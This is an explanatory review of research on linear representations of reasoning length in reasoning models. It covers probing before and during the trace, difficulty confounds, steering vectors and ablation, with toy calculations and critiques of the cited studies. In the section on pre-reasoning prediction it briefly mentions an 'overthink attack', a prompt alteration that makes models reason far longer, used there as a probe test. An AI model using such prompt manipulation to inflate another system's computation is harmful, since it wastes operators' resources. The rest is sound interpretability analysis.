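# Linear representations of reasoning length in language models and their ablation

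## What would it mean for a model to encode reasoning length along a direction?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du et al., 2025), a survey of such models, splits their output into a reasoning process and a final answer. In DeepSeek-R1, the open model from which much of this research starts, the reasoning trace is the text between two special tokens, an opening think tag and a closing one.

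In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) ran a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Its reasoning traces averaged about 185 tokens (words or fragments of words) on elementary-school questions and about 4,300 on hard competition problems. Long traces take time and money, and Yue and colleagues describe models that take more than twenty steps on a three-step problem. But Sun and colleagues found that models of this family make mistakes unusually often when they stop early. They attribute this to a single direction in the model's internal activations that they say governs reasoning length, and they report better accuracy after removing the part that points toward short reasoning from the weights of a few components. Whether their account holds depends partly on what "governs" means, because the word can cover several different claims, and in practice some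 can be true when others are false.

### Measuring a trace

Sun and colleagues measure reasoning length by counting only the tokens between the think tags, not those in the question or final answer. They cap the length at 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, depending on the experiment, and prompt the model to finalise its answer when it reaches the cap. Under the higher cap, a trace that would have run to 30,000 tokens is therefore averaged in as 16,384. This matters mainly on the hardest problems, where their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averages 6,360 tokens with a standard deviation of 5,336, so the 16,384-token cap is less than two standard deviations above the mean.

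A reasoning trace ends when the model samples the closing think tag, which is a token like any other, and nothing in the architecture stores a target length. If the chance of sampling the tag were a constant 1 in 1,000 at every token, the expected length would be 1,000 tokens. Adding 0.69 to the tag's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, would double the odds and cut the expected length to about 500. Real probabilities are far from constant, but the example shows that a small change applied at every token can halve a trace. A "length direction" could therefore reflect something like a plan that exists before the trace begins, or just a persistent bias for or against stopping.

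The test problems come from several mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH has harder problems in five levels of difficulty, and researchers often test on level 1 (easiest) and level 5 (hardest) separately. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. The elementary mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 378 questions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students.

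All of these benchmarks are old, and current frontier models have largely solved them. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that even QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, scored 95.9% on MATH-500. The benchmarks are still useful here because they provide a ready supply of problems with checkable answers, and because they lead small open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, to produce reasoning traces of very different lengths.

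### The residual stream as a sum

At each token position a transformer carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream: 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance. Every layer adds to this list twice, once through its attention heads and once through its MLP layer. Sun and colleagues give an equation for each of the two updates; in a lighter notation they are

$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell(N(h_{\ell-1}))$$

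$$h_\ell = m_\ell + F_\ell(N(m_\ell))$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the stream halfway through the layer, and $h_\ell$ is the stream the next layer receives. $A_\ell$ is the attention heads, $F_\ell$ is the MLP, and $N$ is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. Each attention head gathers information from the current and earlier token positions, then multiplies the result by its output projection matrix to produce a vector the same size as the stream. The attention term is the sum of these vectors. The MLP processes each position separately.

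*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Each component adds its output to the stream, so it can influence any later component. A direction in the stream is a unit vector $\hat v$, and the amount of an activation $h$ that lies along it is the dot product $h\cdot\hat v$. Because $h$ is a sum, this amount is also a sum, with one term for the token's initial embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer so far. If a head writes $(-2,-1)$ into a two-dimensional stream and $\hat v=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the head contributes $-2.2$ along $\hat v$.

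The accounting shows exactly how much each component wrote along a direction, but not how later layers use it, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes, the model still contains layer normalisation, attention softmaxes and MLP nonlinearities.

### Finding a direction, and interfering with it

Keep the two-number stream. Suppose activations average $(5, 2)$ over long traces and $(1, -1)$ over short ones. The difference in means is

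$$v = \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}$$

which gives $v=(4,3)$, a vector of size 5, and so the unit vector $\hat v=(0.8,\,0.6)$ from before. This is the length direction of the toy model. The method fits nothing, and it will return some vector for any two groups of traces whatever, including those a model happened to write on Mondays and on Tuesdays. That a difference in means exists is no evidence of anything. The evidence has to come from what one can do with it.

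A linear probe starts from the measured lengths instead:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

The researcher picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the prediction $\hat y$ closest to the true token counts. With $w=(100,\,200)$ and $b=500$, the prediction for the activation $h=(3,1)$ is 1,000 tokens. Probes are about a decade old, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists sentence length among the properties that early studies tried to extract. Sheng and colleagues fit their probe by Lasso regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty is there to keep a probe with thousands of inputs from memorising its training problems. The probe's weights $(100,200)$ do not point the same way as $(4,3)$, and need not in general.

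Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ the activation $(3,1)$ becomes $(5,\,2.5)$, and its component along $\hat v$ rises from 3.0 to 5.5. The toy probe's prediction also rises from 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, but this follows arithmetically from the new activation and would happen even if the model's traces did not change. Testing whether the intervention affects reasoning length therefore requires measuring the traces themselves.

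Ablation takes the component out:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Now $(3,1)$ becomes $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, whose component along $\hat v$ is zero. The same operation works on weights. Replacing a head's output projection $W$ with $W(I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})$ prevents that head from writing along $\hat v$, whatever its input, but other parts of the model still can. Ablating the activations at some layer removes the component along $\hat v$ regardless of which part of the model wrote it, so the two edits can have quite different effects.

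Ablation can also shift activations toward those of short traces. In the toy model, long traces average 5.2 along $\hat v$ and short traces average 0.2, so setting this component to zero puts every activation near the short-trace average along $\hat v$ rather than at a neutral value. Information about length may also remain after ablation. The toy probe still partly works because $w$ has a component perpendicular to $v$. It predicts 400 tokens for $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and different lengths for other ablated activations.

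### Readable, steerable, needed

"Length is encoded linearly" can mean that length is readable, so that a linear probe predicts it on held-out problems. It can mean that length is steerable, so that adding multiples of $v$ makes traces longer or shorter. It can also mean that the model needs $v$, so that ablating it changes how the model sets length.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for often conflating the formation of a linear representation with the model's use of it. They propose tying every claim to one model, one place in the model, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% when distinguishing "my" stones from "yours".

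Work on reasoning length has a milder form of the same problem, because the term is used for directions computed from different activations. Sheng and colleagues take activations at the opening think tag, before any trace exists, so their direction can only reflect the question. Sun and colleagues average activations over all the tokens of a finished trace, so their direction may also reflect what long traces contain, such as self-correction and second attempts.

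Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it are the same, under a suitable definition of the angle between vectors. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the final layer, just before the model picks a token, and most probing and steering happens in intermediate layers. The proof also doesn't address whether the model needs that direction. The theorem sets a demanding standard for steering. A vector must change the target concept without changing concepts that can vary independently of it, so one that lengthens reasoning traces and also makes them sloppier would fail.

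*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that a model doesn't necessarily need information that a probe can read from its activations. In BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, a linear probe recovered the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for always guessing the more common label. The researchers then removed one direction after another until no linear classifier could do better than that guess. Word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. (When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by about one point.) A probe recovered fine-grained parts of speech with similar accuracy, 89.5%, but removing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removal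 harmed word prediction.

That experiment included a control that matters for all work based on ablation. Erasing parts of speech meant deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random directions instead lowered word-prediction accuracy to 56%. Deleting the part-of-speech directions lowered it to 12%, and only the difference between the two results can be attributed to parts of speech.

In a more recent preprint, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the activations into thousands of learned features. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False output responds to them. The top 16 features on each list had only 2 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing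 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, although it changed the probe's output much more. The study covers one probe on one True/False task, where the direction as a whole did affect behaviour, but it suggests that a good probe can put much of its weight on features the model hardly uses for the behaviour in question.

Harder problems produce longer reasoning traces, so a probe for length can score well by detecting only difficulty. Park and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical example. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect whether the text is about men.

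Successful steering along $v$ shows that changing activations in that direction can change reasoning length, but it leaves open whether the model normally uses $v$ to set length. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on twelve simple word tasks. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, could not recover the right answer at any layer. In 3, the logit lens recovered the answer but steering failed. The evidence that steering can work without decodability is weaker than the title suggests, because the logit lens is a narrower tool than a trained probe, and a small nonlinear probe later found the answer in five of the ten cases. A result that Nadaf cites from Goldman-Wetzler and Turner matters more for reasoning length. They found over 800 nearly orthogonal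 vectors that all induce the same behaviour, and a model is unlikely to depend on each of them.

Ablation comes closest to testing whether a direction is necessary, but its results can mislead in two ways. If length does not change, other directions may carry the same information, as in the toy model. If something does change, the direction may have carried information besides reasoning length. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a medical case in which 88% of the signal separating two groups of activations overlapped with computation the task required, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. This second error is especially likely with length, because a model with general damage may fail to produce the closing think tag and continue until it reaches the length cap. The longer traces could then be mistaken for evidence that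 the direction controls reasoning length.

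## Can reasoning length be predicted from activations before the reasoning starts?

Reasoning length can be predicted to a fair degree before the reasoning starts, at least in mathematics. Sheng and colleagues gave MATH problems to five reasoning models, counted the tokens in each reasoning trace, and tried to predict the count from the activation at the opening think tag. They fitted a separate Lasso regression at every layer on nine tenths of the problems and tested it on the rest. Four of the models were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and the fifth was QwQ-32B.

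On the test problems, predicted and actual lengths correlated at more than 0.8 across these models, and at 0.84 in the paper's lead example. Deeper layers gave better predictions. All five models, including QwQ, came from the Qwen family, but the researchers later added an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 in layers 25 to 30.

A correlation of 0.84 means that the predictions account for about 71% of the variance in length, but the errors are still large. If lengths had a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 1,600. Such a probe can usually tell a problem that will take 1,000 tokens from one that will take 8,000, but it cannot reliably tell whether a problem will take 3,000 or 4,000.

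Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of a trace before they write its first token. The correlation establishes the weaker claim that length can be predicted from the activations at the opening tag. Their evidence for planning comes largely from a second set of measurements, which concern difficulty.

### Five difficulty levels on one line

Sheng and colleagues averaged the activations at the opening tag over the problems of each of MATH's five levels and subtracted the average for level 1:

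$$r_i = \bar h_{\text{level }i} - \bar h_{\text{level }1}, \qquad i = 2,3,4,5$$

Each of the four vectors is the difference in mean activations between hard and easy problems. The vectors are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity is about 0.99 in the layer where they agree best, an angle of 8 degrees, and stays above 0.9 across the layers of the Qwen models. They are less closely aligned in Llama, where the level-5 vector has cosine similarities of only 0.90 to 0.94 with the other three at layer 31.

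Some of this agreement is expected because all four vectors subtract the same level-1 average. If the five averages lay in unrelated directions at equal distances from a common centre, any two of the vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5. The observed 0.99 is far above that, so the averages for the five levels lie close to a straight line.

The vectors also grow in magnitude as the problems get harder, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens those problems take. When the researchers fed the average of the four vectors, scaled by 0.2, into their length probe, it returned a positive number of tokens at most layers. They count both results as further signs that the model uses this direction to plan length.

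These two results add less than they seem to. For a linear probe, the average prediction over a group is the same as the prediction for the group's average activation. Applying the probe's weights $w$ to one of the difficulty vectors therefore gives

$$w\cdot r_i = \bar y_i - \bar y_1$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the average length that the probe predicts for level $i$. Harder levels have longer traces, so any probe that gets the averages roughly right must give a positive number here. And if the four vectors share one direction, the same equation forces their sizes to be proportional to the extra tokens. (The paper's formula also adds the probe's constant $b$, so the reported prediction could come out positive even where $w\cdot r_i$ is not.) What remains is two independent facts, that length is predictable and that the difficulty levels line up. Neither shows that the model plans length. The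 researchers also steer the models along the average vector, and trace lengths do change, but that is evidence about steerability.

### Is the probe reading length or difficulty?

The difficulty vectors contrast easy problems with hard ones, not short traces with long ones at equal difficulty. The probe's training problems also confound length with difficulty.

A hypothetical example illustrates how well a probe could predict reasoning length from difficulty alone. Suppose five difficulty levels contain equally many problems, their average lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. A probe that detected only the level would reach a correlation of 0.82 with length. If the standard deviation within each level were 2,000 tokens, the correlation would be 0.58.

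The lengths of real traces vary more than that. For Sun and colleagues' smallest model on the hardest problems, the standard deviation was more than 80% of the mean. So the five official levels are probably too coarse to produce 0.84 by themselves, and the probe must be detecting something finer.

It may just be a finer measure of difficulty. It may also be the question's topic or length, both of which are set before the opening tag. A counting problem with a dozen cases, for example, takes longer to write out than a one-line equation. Sheng and colleagues do not report what would be the most useful baseline, which is how well difficulty level, topic and question length together predict reasoning length without any activations.

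The probe may be predicting reasoning length from information in the question alone, much as a good mathematics teacher can tell from an exam paper which questions will take pupils a full page. A direct check would be to fit the same probe to the activations of an ordinary language model that reads the problem but doesn't go on to solve it. If this second probe also predicted the reasoning model's lengths with a correlation of 0.84, there would be little reason to think that the reasoning model plans how long its reasoning will be.

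Another check is to predict length within a single difficulty level, which removes the broad trend from easy to hard. Sheng and colleagues do not report this either. Even if the prediction succeeded, some doubt would remain, because the levels are human labels, and *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small model can need long reasoning for a problem that a large model solves with almost none. It would be better to compare problems that the same model solves equally often. Sheng and colleagues could estimate these solve rates from their existing data, since they sampled eight answers per problem to measure accuracy.

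Such a test could well support a separate length signal, because traces can be long for reasons other than difficulty. Tu and colleagues used a language model to find the first step in each trace where the correct answer appears. In the median trace, this step came 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller model in the same family. More than half of a typical trace therefore comes after the correct answer first appears, and how long a model keeps checking need not depend much on how hard the problem was.

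### What repeated samples can settle

Sampling one question many times controls for difficulty, topic and wording, but it cannot test a probe applied before the trace begins. The model computes the activation at the opening tag from the prompt alone, so the activation and the probe's prediction are the same in every sample, even though the reasoning length varies.

Repeated samples can instead put a ceiling on the probe, because nothing that varies between samples of one question was settled at the opening tag. How low the ceiling lies depends on how traces end. Take the simplest model, in which the chance of sampling the end-of-thinking token is constant throughout a trace but differs from question to question. Let the expected length have mean $m$ and variance $V$ across questions. With a constant chance of stopping, the lengths for a single question have a standard deviation about equal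 to their mean, and a perfect probe, one that knew the expected length for every question, would reach a correlation $\rho$ with

$$\rho^2 = \frac{V}{V + (V + m^2)} < \frac{1}{2}$$

So $\rho$ could not exceed 0.71, ignoring the cap on length. The measured correlations are higher. If each length in the regression came from a single trace, this rules out a constant chance of ending at each token, even one that varies by question. But if each length was an average over eight traces, the limit rises to 0.94 and the measured correlations no longer rule this out.

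Showing that the chance of ending the reasoning varies from token to token would not establish that the model plans its length either. The end-of-thinking token might be unlikely until the model has found and checked an answer, and likely from then on. Hard problems would take longer to reach that point, so a probe that detected difficulty would predict length quite well even if nothing in the activations represented a number of tokens. This seems to me the main alternative to planning, and the correlations are consistent with it.

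The same rival account also predicts that the final part of a trace will look different from the rest. Later work has begun to test this prediction.

Sheng and colleagues ran one experiment that changes reasoning length while keeping the question the same. They took 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and made a second version of each with an "overthink attack", which alters the prompt so that reasoning models produce much longer reasoning but still answer the original question correctly. The probe predicted much longer traces for the attacked versions. This is encouraging because the probe was trained only on mathematics, but the attack changes the text of the prompt, and a probe for difficulty or prompt length might respond in the same way. A sharper test would be to request brevity with prompts of the form "Use at most k tokens", which Yue and colleagues describe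 and which leave the problem unchanged. If the traces get shorter and the probe's prediction drops to match, the probe is tracking length.

### Reading progress during the trace

Once reasoning starts, different samples for the same question diverge, and so do their activations. A researcher could take the activations at token 500 from several traces of one question and test whether a probe can identify which traces will end soonest. Difficulty and elapsed length would be the same for every trace, so neither could explain the probe's success.

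Several groups have built probes for activations at this stage. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, monitor a model's progress through its trace with a "thinking progress vector" and manipulate that progress to shorten the reasoning. Yue and colleagues mention a related estimator by Liu and Wang, a recurrent network that takes the sequence of activations and predicts the best point to stop.

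Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, train a small non-linear network with 82,000 parameters to estimate the fraction of the trace that remains. Its input is the activations at the latest eight tokens from one layer (layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B), and its target at token $i$ of a trace with $N$ tokens is $1 - i/N$. They train it on traces from only 200 questions. To convert the estimates into a length, they fit a straight line to all the estimates so far, starting from 1, and extend it to zero. If the estimates fall steadily to 0.9 by token 500, the line reaches zero at token 5,000.

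On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predicting length by way of fractions gave a total error of 32% of the total true length for Qwen3-4B and 27% for Qwen3-8B. Always predicting the average length gave errors of 57% and 50%, and the same network trained to output a length directly did no better overall, at 49% and 58%. Using fractions helped most when test traces were much shorter than training traces. For models trained on questions about images and tested on questions about videos, the error was 45% to 50% with fractions and 480% to 1,040% with direct prediction.

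The predicted fractions were off by 0.16 and 0.13 on GPQA-Diamond. Yang and colleagues compare this with using the probability of the end-of-thinking token as the prediction, which gives an error of 0.4999. The paper calls these errors relative, but they appear to be absolute, because always predicting zero would give an absolute error of 0.5. On that scale, always predicting that half is left would give an error of 0.25. The trained predictor's error is lower than that by between a third and a half, which is a moderate improvement.

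The method cannot estimate a trace's length at the opening tag, although the paper's subtitle describes the estimate as "ahead of time". The fraction of reasoning remaining starts at 1 for every trace, and after eight tokens it is 0.984 for a 500-token trace and 0.9996 for a 20,000-token trace. The error figures are averages over whole traces, so they are evidence about how well the method tracks progress, but little evidence about whether the model plans its reasoning length in advance.

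Yang and colleagues describe a trace as a Bernoulli process, in which every token has the same chance of being the last. The expected remaining length of such a trace is the same after 3,000 tokens as at the start, so the gauge would have no progress to measure. The gauge's success is therefore evidence against the paper's own description, and it is consistent with the model becoming more likely to stop as its work nears completion.

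### Remaining length under the name of difficulty

Tu and colleagues use a linear probe to predict the number of tokens left before the end-of-thinking token. They treat each blank line in a trace as the end of a step and give the probe the activation there. Because a few very long traces would dominate a fit to raw counts, they take the logarithms of the counts and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They fit the probe on traces from 600 MATH problems using ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

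On held-out data, the probe accounted for 64% of the variance in log length for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 73% for QwQ-32B, 74% for Qwen3-14B and 80% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For raw token counts, it accounted for 50% to 62% of the variance, with an average error of 1,735 to 2,577 tokens. The correlation of 0.84 at the opening tag corresponds to 71% of the variance in raw counts. The models and samples differ, so the two results can't be ranked, but there is no sign that a linear probe predicts length much better from activations inside the trace than from activations before it.

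*DyCon* does not make clear how far into the trace it predicts remaining length. Its main text describes a fit at every step, but its appendix describes one at the first step only. In a test on AIME 2025 problems, the remaining length averaged 21,959 tokens and the model's outputs averaged 22,708, so the predictions must come from close to the start, where remaining and total length are nearly equal. For that test, at least, *DyCon* is closer to another study of early prediction than to a study of progress through the trace.

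In the same test, the probe predicted 16,211 tokens on average, 26% too few. Its average prediction was 13% too low on MATH-500, 16% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of olympiad problems. A fit to logarithms tends to underestimate length, because converting an average logarithm back into tokens gives less than the average number of tokens. These percentages compare averages, so overestimates and underestimates on individual traces cancel out, and the typical error on a single trace could be much larger.

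Tu and colleagues call the predicted quantity difficulty, but their target is remaining length on the rescaled logarithmic scale. They report that predicted difficulty closely matches the "ground truth", which is this same length measure. In their plots of the activations, the region of easy problems largely overlaps with the region of short remaining lengths. They take this overlap as a reason to use length as a stand-in for difficulty, but it also makes it hard to tell which of the two a probe detects.

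One of their transfer tests partly distinguishes the two. They applied the probe fitted on MATH to MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that tests whether a model keeps track of context and instructions. The probe's average prediction was 0.64, against a true value of 0.48. On their scale, a gap of 0.16 is a factor of about four in tokens, so the probe predicted traces roughly four times too long. It did better on GPQA (predicted 0.61, true 0.67) and on a set of common-sense questions (predicted 0.59, true 0.54). One explanation is that the probe responds to some property of the prompt that accompanies long traces in mathematics but not in conversation. After the researchers refitted the probe on a mixture of all four kinds of task, its average predictions matched the true averages on each. This shows that a single linear probe can fit all four, but not which property the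 original probe responded to.

Probes inside the trace can also pick up on wording that signals the ending. Tu and colleagues trained a recurrent network to detect the step at which a model first reaches the correct answer. It was accurate, but it had often learned to recognise phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion". When they used it to end traces early, it cut some off after a wrong first conclusion that the model would have gone on to correct.

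*ROM* (2026) includes such controls, though it predicts the point where a trace turns from productive to redundant rather than the trace's length. The researchers took the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each such point in 61 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on MATH-500 problems. A classifier given only a token's position did no better than chance. One given single words and word pairs reached 63.4% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations still reached 84.6% after the researchers regressed out what the words could predict. In 11 traces, a failed attempt came before a successful one, so comparing the two holds the problem and writing style constant. The probe's AUROC on these traces was 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample is small, but if a length probe passed a similar test across several traces of one question, its predictions would have to depend on more than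 the question's difficulty.

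## Does steering along a length direction change how long a model reasons?

Steering along a length direction has changed how long models reason in almost every test so far. Researchers have built such directions in at least five ways, and adding them to a model's activations has changed the length of its reasoning traces on mathematics each time, in one case by three quarters. It is harder to say why, because steering can make a model stop sooner, write more tersely or malfunction, and any of these changes the token count.

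### How ThinkEdit builds and applies its direction

Sun and colleagues start from a model's responses to 1,000 problems in the GSM8K training set. They put responses with reasoning traces over 1,000 tokens in a long set and those with traces under 100 tokens in a short set, and discard the rest. They then feed each problem back into the model with its finished trace and record the residual stream at every token of the trace. They record it twice per layer, once after the attention heads add their output and once after the MLP does.

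For each recording point at layer $\ell$, the average over the long set $D$ is

$$\bar h_{\ell,\text{long}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h_\ell(i,t)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in trace $i$. The inner average comes first, so a trace of 4,000 tokens counts for no more than one of 1,001. Subtracting the same average over the short set gives the length direction. A model with 32 layers gets 64 of these vectors, and the only label that any of them needs is a token count.

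The researchers steer the model by adding $\alpha$ times each layer's own vector at all layers at once, with $\alpha$ between −0.08 and +0.08. They test the after-attention and after-MLP vectors separately.

Even at a strength of 0.08, steering at every layer adds up to a shift that isn't small, because the residual stream carries every addition forward. If every layer had the same vector, adding 0.08 of it at each of 32 layers would shift the stream by 2.56 times the vector, well over the distance between the average short trace and the average long one. The real vectors differ between layers, so the real shift will differ from this figure.

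The tests used three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs: Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The problems were the first 200 in the GSM8K test set and 140 from MATH level 5, 20 from each of seven subject areas. On both sets, positive steering strengths lengthened the reasoning traces and negative ones shortened them, in all three models and with both kinds of vector.

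Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy everywhere, while lengthening it had mixed effects. On GSM8K, lengthening raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points and the 14B model's by less, but lowered the 1.5B model's by about 10 points. On the level-5 problems, lengthening produced no clear gain, and strong lengthening often lowered accuracy.

With 200 problems and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 3 points if the model answers each problem once, so the 10-point changes are probably real. The standard error on the 140 hard problems is also about 3 points, so a modest benefit from longer reasoning could easily go unnoticed.

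One of their examples shows how steering changes the text. The problem asks what percentage of a 20-student dance class takes hip-hop if 20% take contemporary, 25% of the remainder take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. At a strength of −0.04, the 8B model's trace lists instructions for working out each number but contains no arithmetic. The model then closes the trace and does all the arithmetic in its final answer. At +0.04, it finds the answer, adds two fractions that refer to different totals, notices that the results disagree, finds the mistake and solves the whole problem again with variables. Both responses give the correct answer, 60%. But the token count of the short trace overstates how much work was saved, because the model moved some of the work to its final answer.

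### Why the middle layers respond most

Sun and colleagues also steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, using the after-MLP vectors at strengths of +1 and −1. Length and accuracy changed most when they steered a middle layer. They take this as a sign that the middle layers encode the representations that control reasoning length, so they later looked for short-reasoning heads there.

Other behaviours show a similar pattern, however. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B away from toxic text and got their best results at layers 24 and 25. They cite earlier work that also found middle-to-late layers the most effective. This pattern is to be expected of steering in general, because later layers can dilute or overwrite a very early change, and few layers remain to act on a very late one. The single-layer test therefore shows where steering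 is effective, which may not be where the model normally sets the length of its reasoning.

### What else differs between long and short traces

The long and short traces in ThinkEdit's two sets differ not only in length but also in token position and probably in problem difficulty. Every token in the short set is within the first 100 positions of its trace, while at least nine tenths of the tokens in each long trace come after that point. Part of the difference vector must therefore reflect what activations look like later in a text. The researchers also did not match the sets by problem, and a grade-school question that takes over 1,000 tokens is probably harder or more confusingly worded than one that takes 80. To that extent, the length direction is also a difficulty vector, like those that Sheng and colleagues extract from MATH.

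Short and long reasoning traces also differ in style. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest traces that DeepSeek's 7B Qwen model wrote on MATH-500. The short ones averaged 263 tokens and typically opened with "To" or "First". The long ones averaged 24,389 tokens and opened with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the model to open with "To" made its responses 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, and those of the 32B version 3.3 times shorter. On reasoning-heavy tasks, the 7B model kept 60% of its original accuracy and the 32B model kept 68%.

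These models seem to have two fairly distinct styles of reasoning trace, and the opening word strongly influences which one they use. ThinkEdit compares traces under 100 tokens with traces over 1,000, which probably puts a different style in each set. Its length direction may therefore mostly capture the difference in style, with the difference in length following from that.

### Matched pairs and thinking speed

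Lin and colleagues built a vector that avoids most of these issues. For each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, they sampled a fast trace and a slow one from the same model, and kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. To compare activations at about the same position, they cut each fast trace after its first two steps and the slow trace at the step closest to that length, then took the activation at the last token of each piece.

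They then took the fast-minus-slow difference for half of a 4,000-pair sample and the slow-minus-fast difference for the other half, and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. Without the reversal, principal component analysis would normally subtract the mean difference, which is what the researchers want to find. With half the signs flipped, the mean is close to zero and the shared difference between fast and slow becomes the main source of variation. In the later layers, the resulting direction separated fast from slow almost perfectly on the remaining 2,000 pairs.

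They steered only late layers, such as layers 19 to 27 of the 7B model's 28. Positive strengths steer towards fast reasoning, the reverse of ThinkEdit's convention. The strengths also can't be compared across the two scales, because a principal component has length 1. The table gives average changes over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with eight samples per question.

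| Model | Strength 16 | Strength 4 | Strength −4 | Strength −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | −11.2 points, −4,600 tokens | −1.1 points, −1,154 tokens | +1.7 points, +1,607 tokens | +1.3 points, +2,170 tokens |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | −24.9 points, −5,319 tokens | −3.3 points, −1,681 tokens | +2.0 points, +2,104 tokens | +1.4 points, +3,000 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | −3.4 points, −1,962 tokens | −0.2 points, −878 tokens | +1.1 points, +858 tokens | +0.9 points, +1,241 tokens |
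| Qwen3-8B | −3.1 points, −1,755 tokens | −1.4 points, −575 tokens | +1.2 points, +726 tokens | +1.1 points, +1,264 tokens |

Negative steering coefficients again lengthen responses, and positive ones shorten them. The vector was derived only from mathematics data but also works on science questions and code. Its effect varies a lot between models. On MATH-500, the strongest setting shortened the distilled 32B model's responses by 76% but QwQ's by only 20%. Slower reasoning brings small gains, which in every model are slightly smaller at −6 than at −4, even though the traces are longer at −6.

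The most useful evidence on the confounds in ThinkEdit's vector is a comparison of token positions by Lin and colleagues. They built their standard vector from position-matched pieces, then rebuilt it from activations at the first token of each trace, and again from activations at the end of each complete trace. They steered the 7B model with each vector on GPQA-Diamond, where its unsteered responses averaged 6,189 tokens. At strength 8, the standard vector shortened responses by 2,477 tokens, the first-token vector by 1,317 and the end-of-trace vector by 863. The order was the same when they lengthened the traces. Since the position-matched vector had the largest effect, a difference in token position is not necessary for controlling length.

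The two pieces in each of those pairs are equally long, so this vector cannot reflect how much text the model has already written. It must reflect how the model is writing, and changing that changes how much more the model writes. The first-token result also supports this. At that position the model has written only an opening word such as "To" or "Okay", yet the vector from there produced about half of the shortening.

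Steering also produces better short traces than cutting reasoning off. When Lin and colleagues stopped unsteered traces at the same average length per question and asked for an answer, accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than with steering. Slow steering also worked better than appending "Wait" to prolong the reasoning. Three rounds of appending "Wait" added about 5,300 tokens to the 7B model's responses and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

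The researchers then varied the steering strength within a trace. They estimated each token's difficulty from how much predictions from early layers disagreed with the final layer's. If a token's difficulty stood out against the previous eight, they set the strength to −4. Otherwise, they raised it in steps of 2 up to a maximum of 4. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and token use fell by 8.6%.

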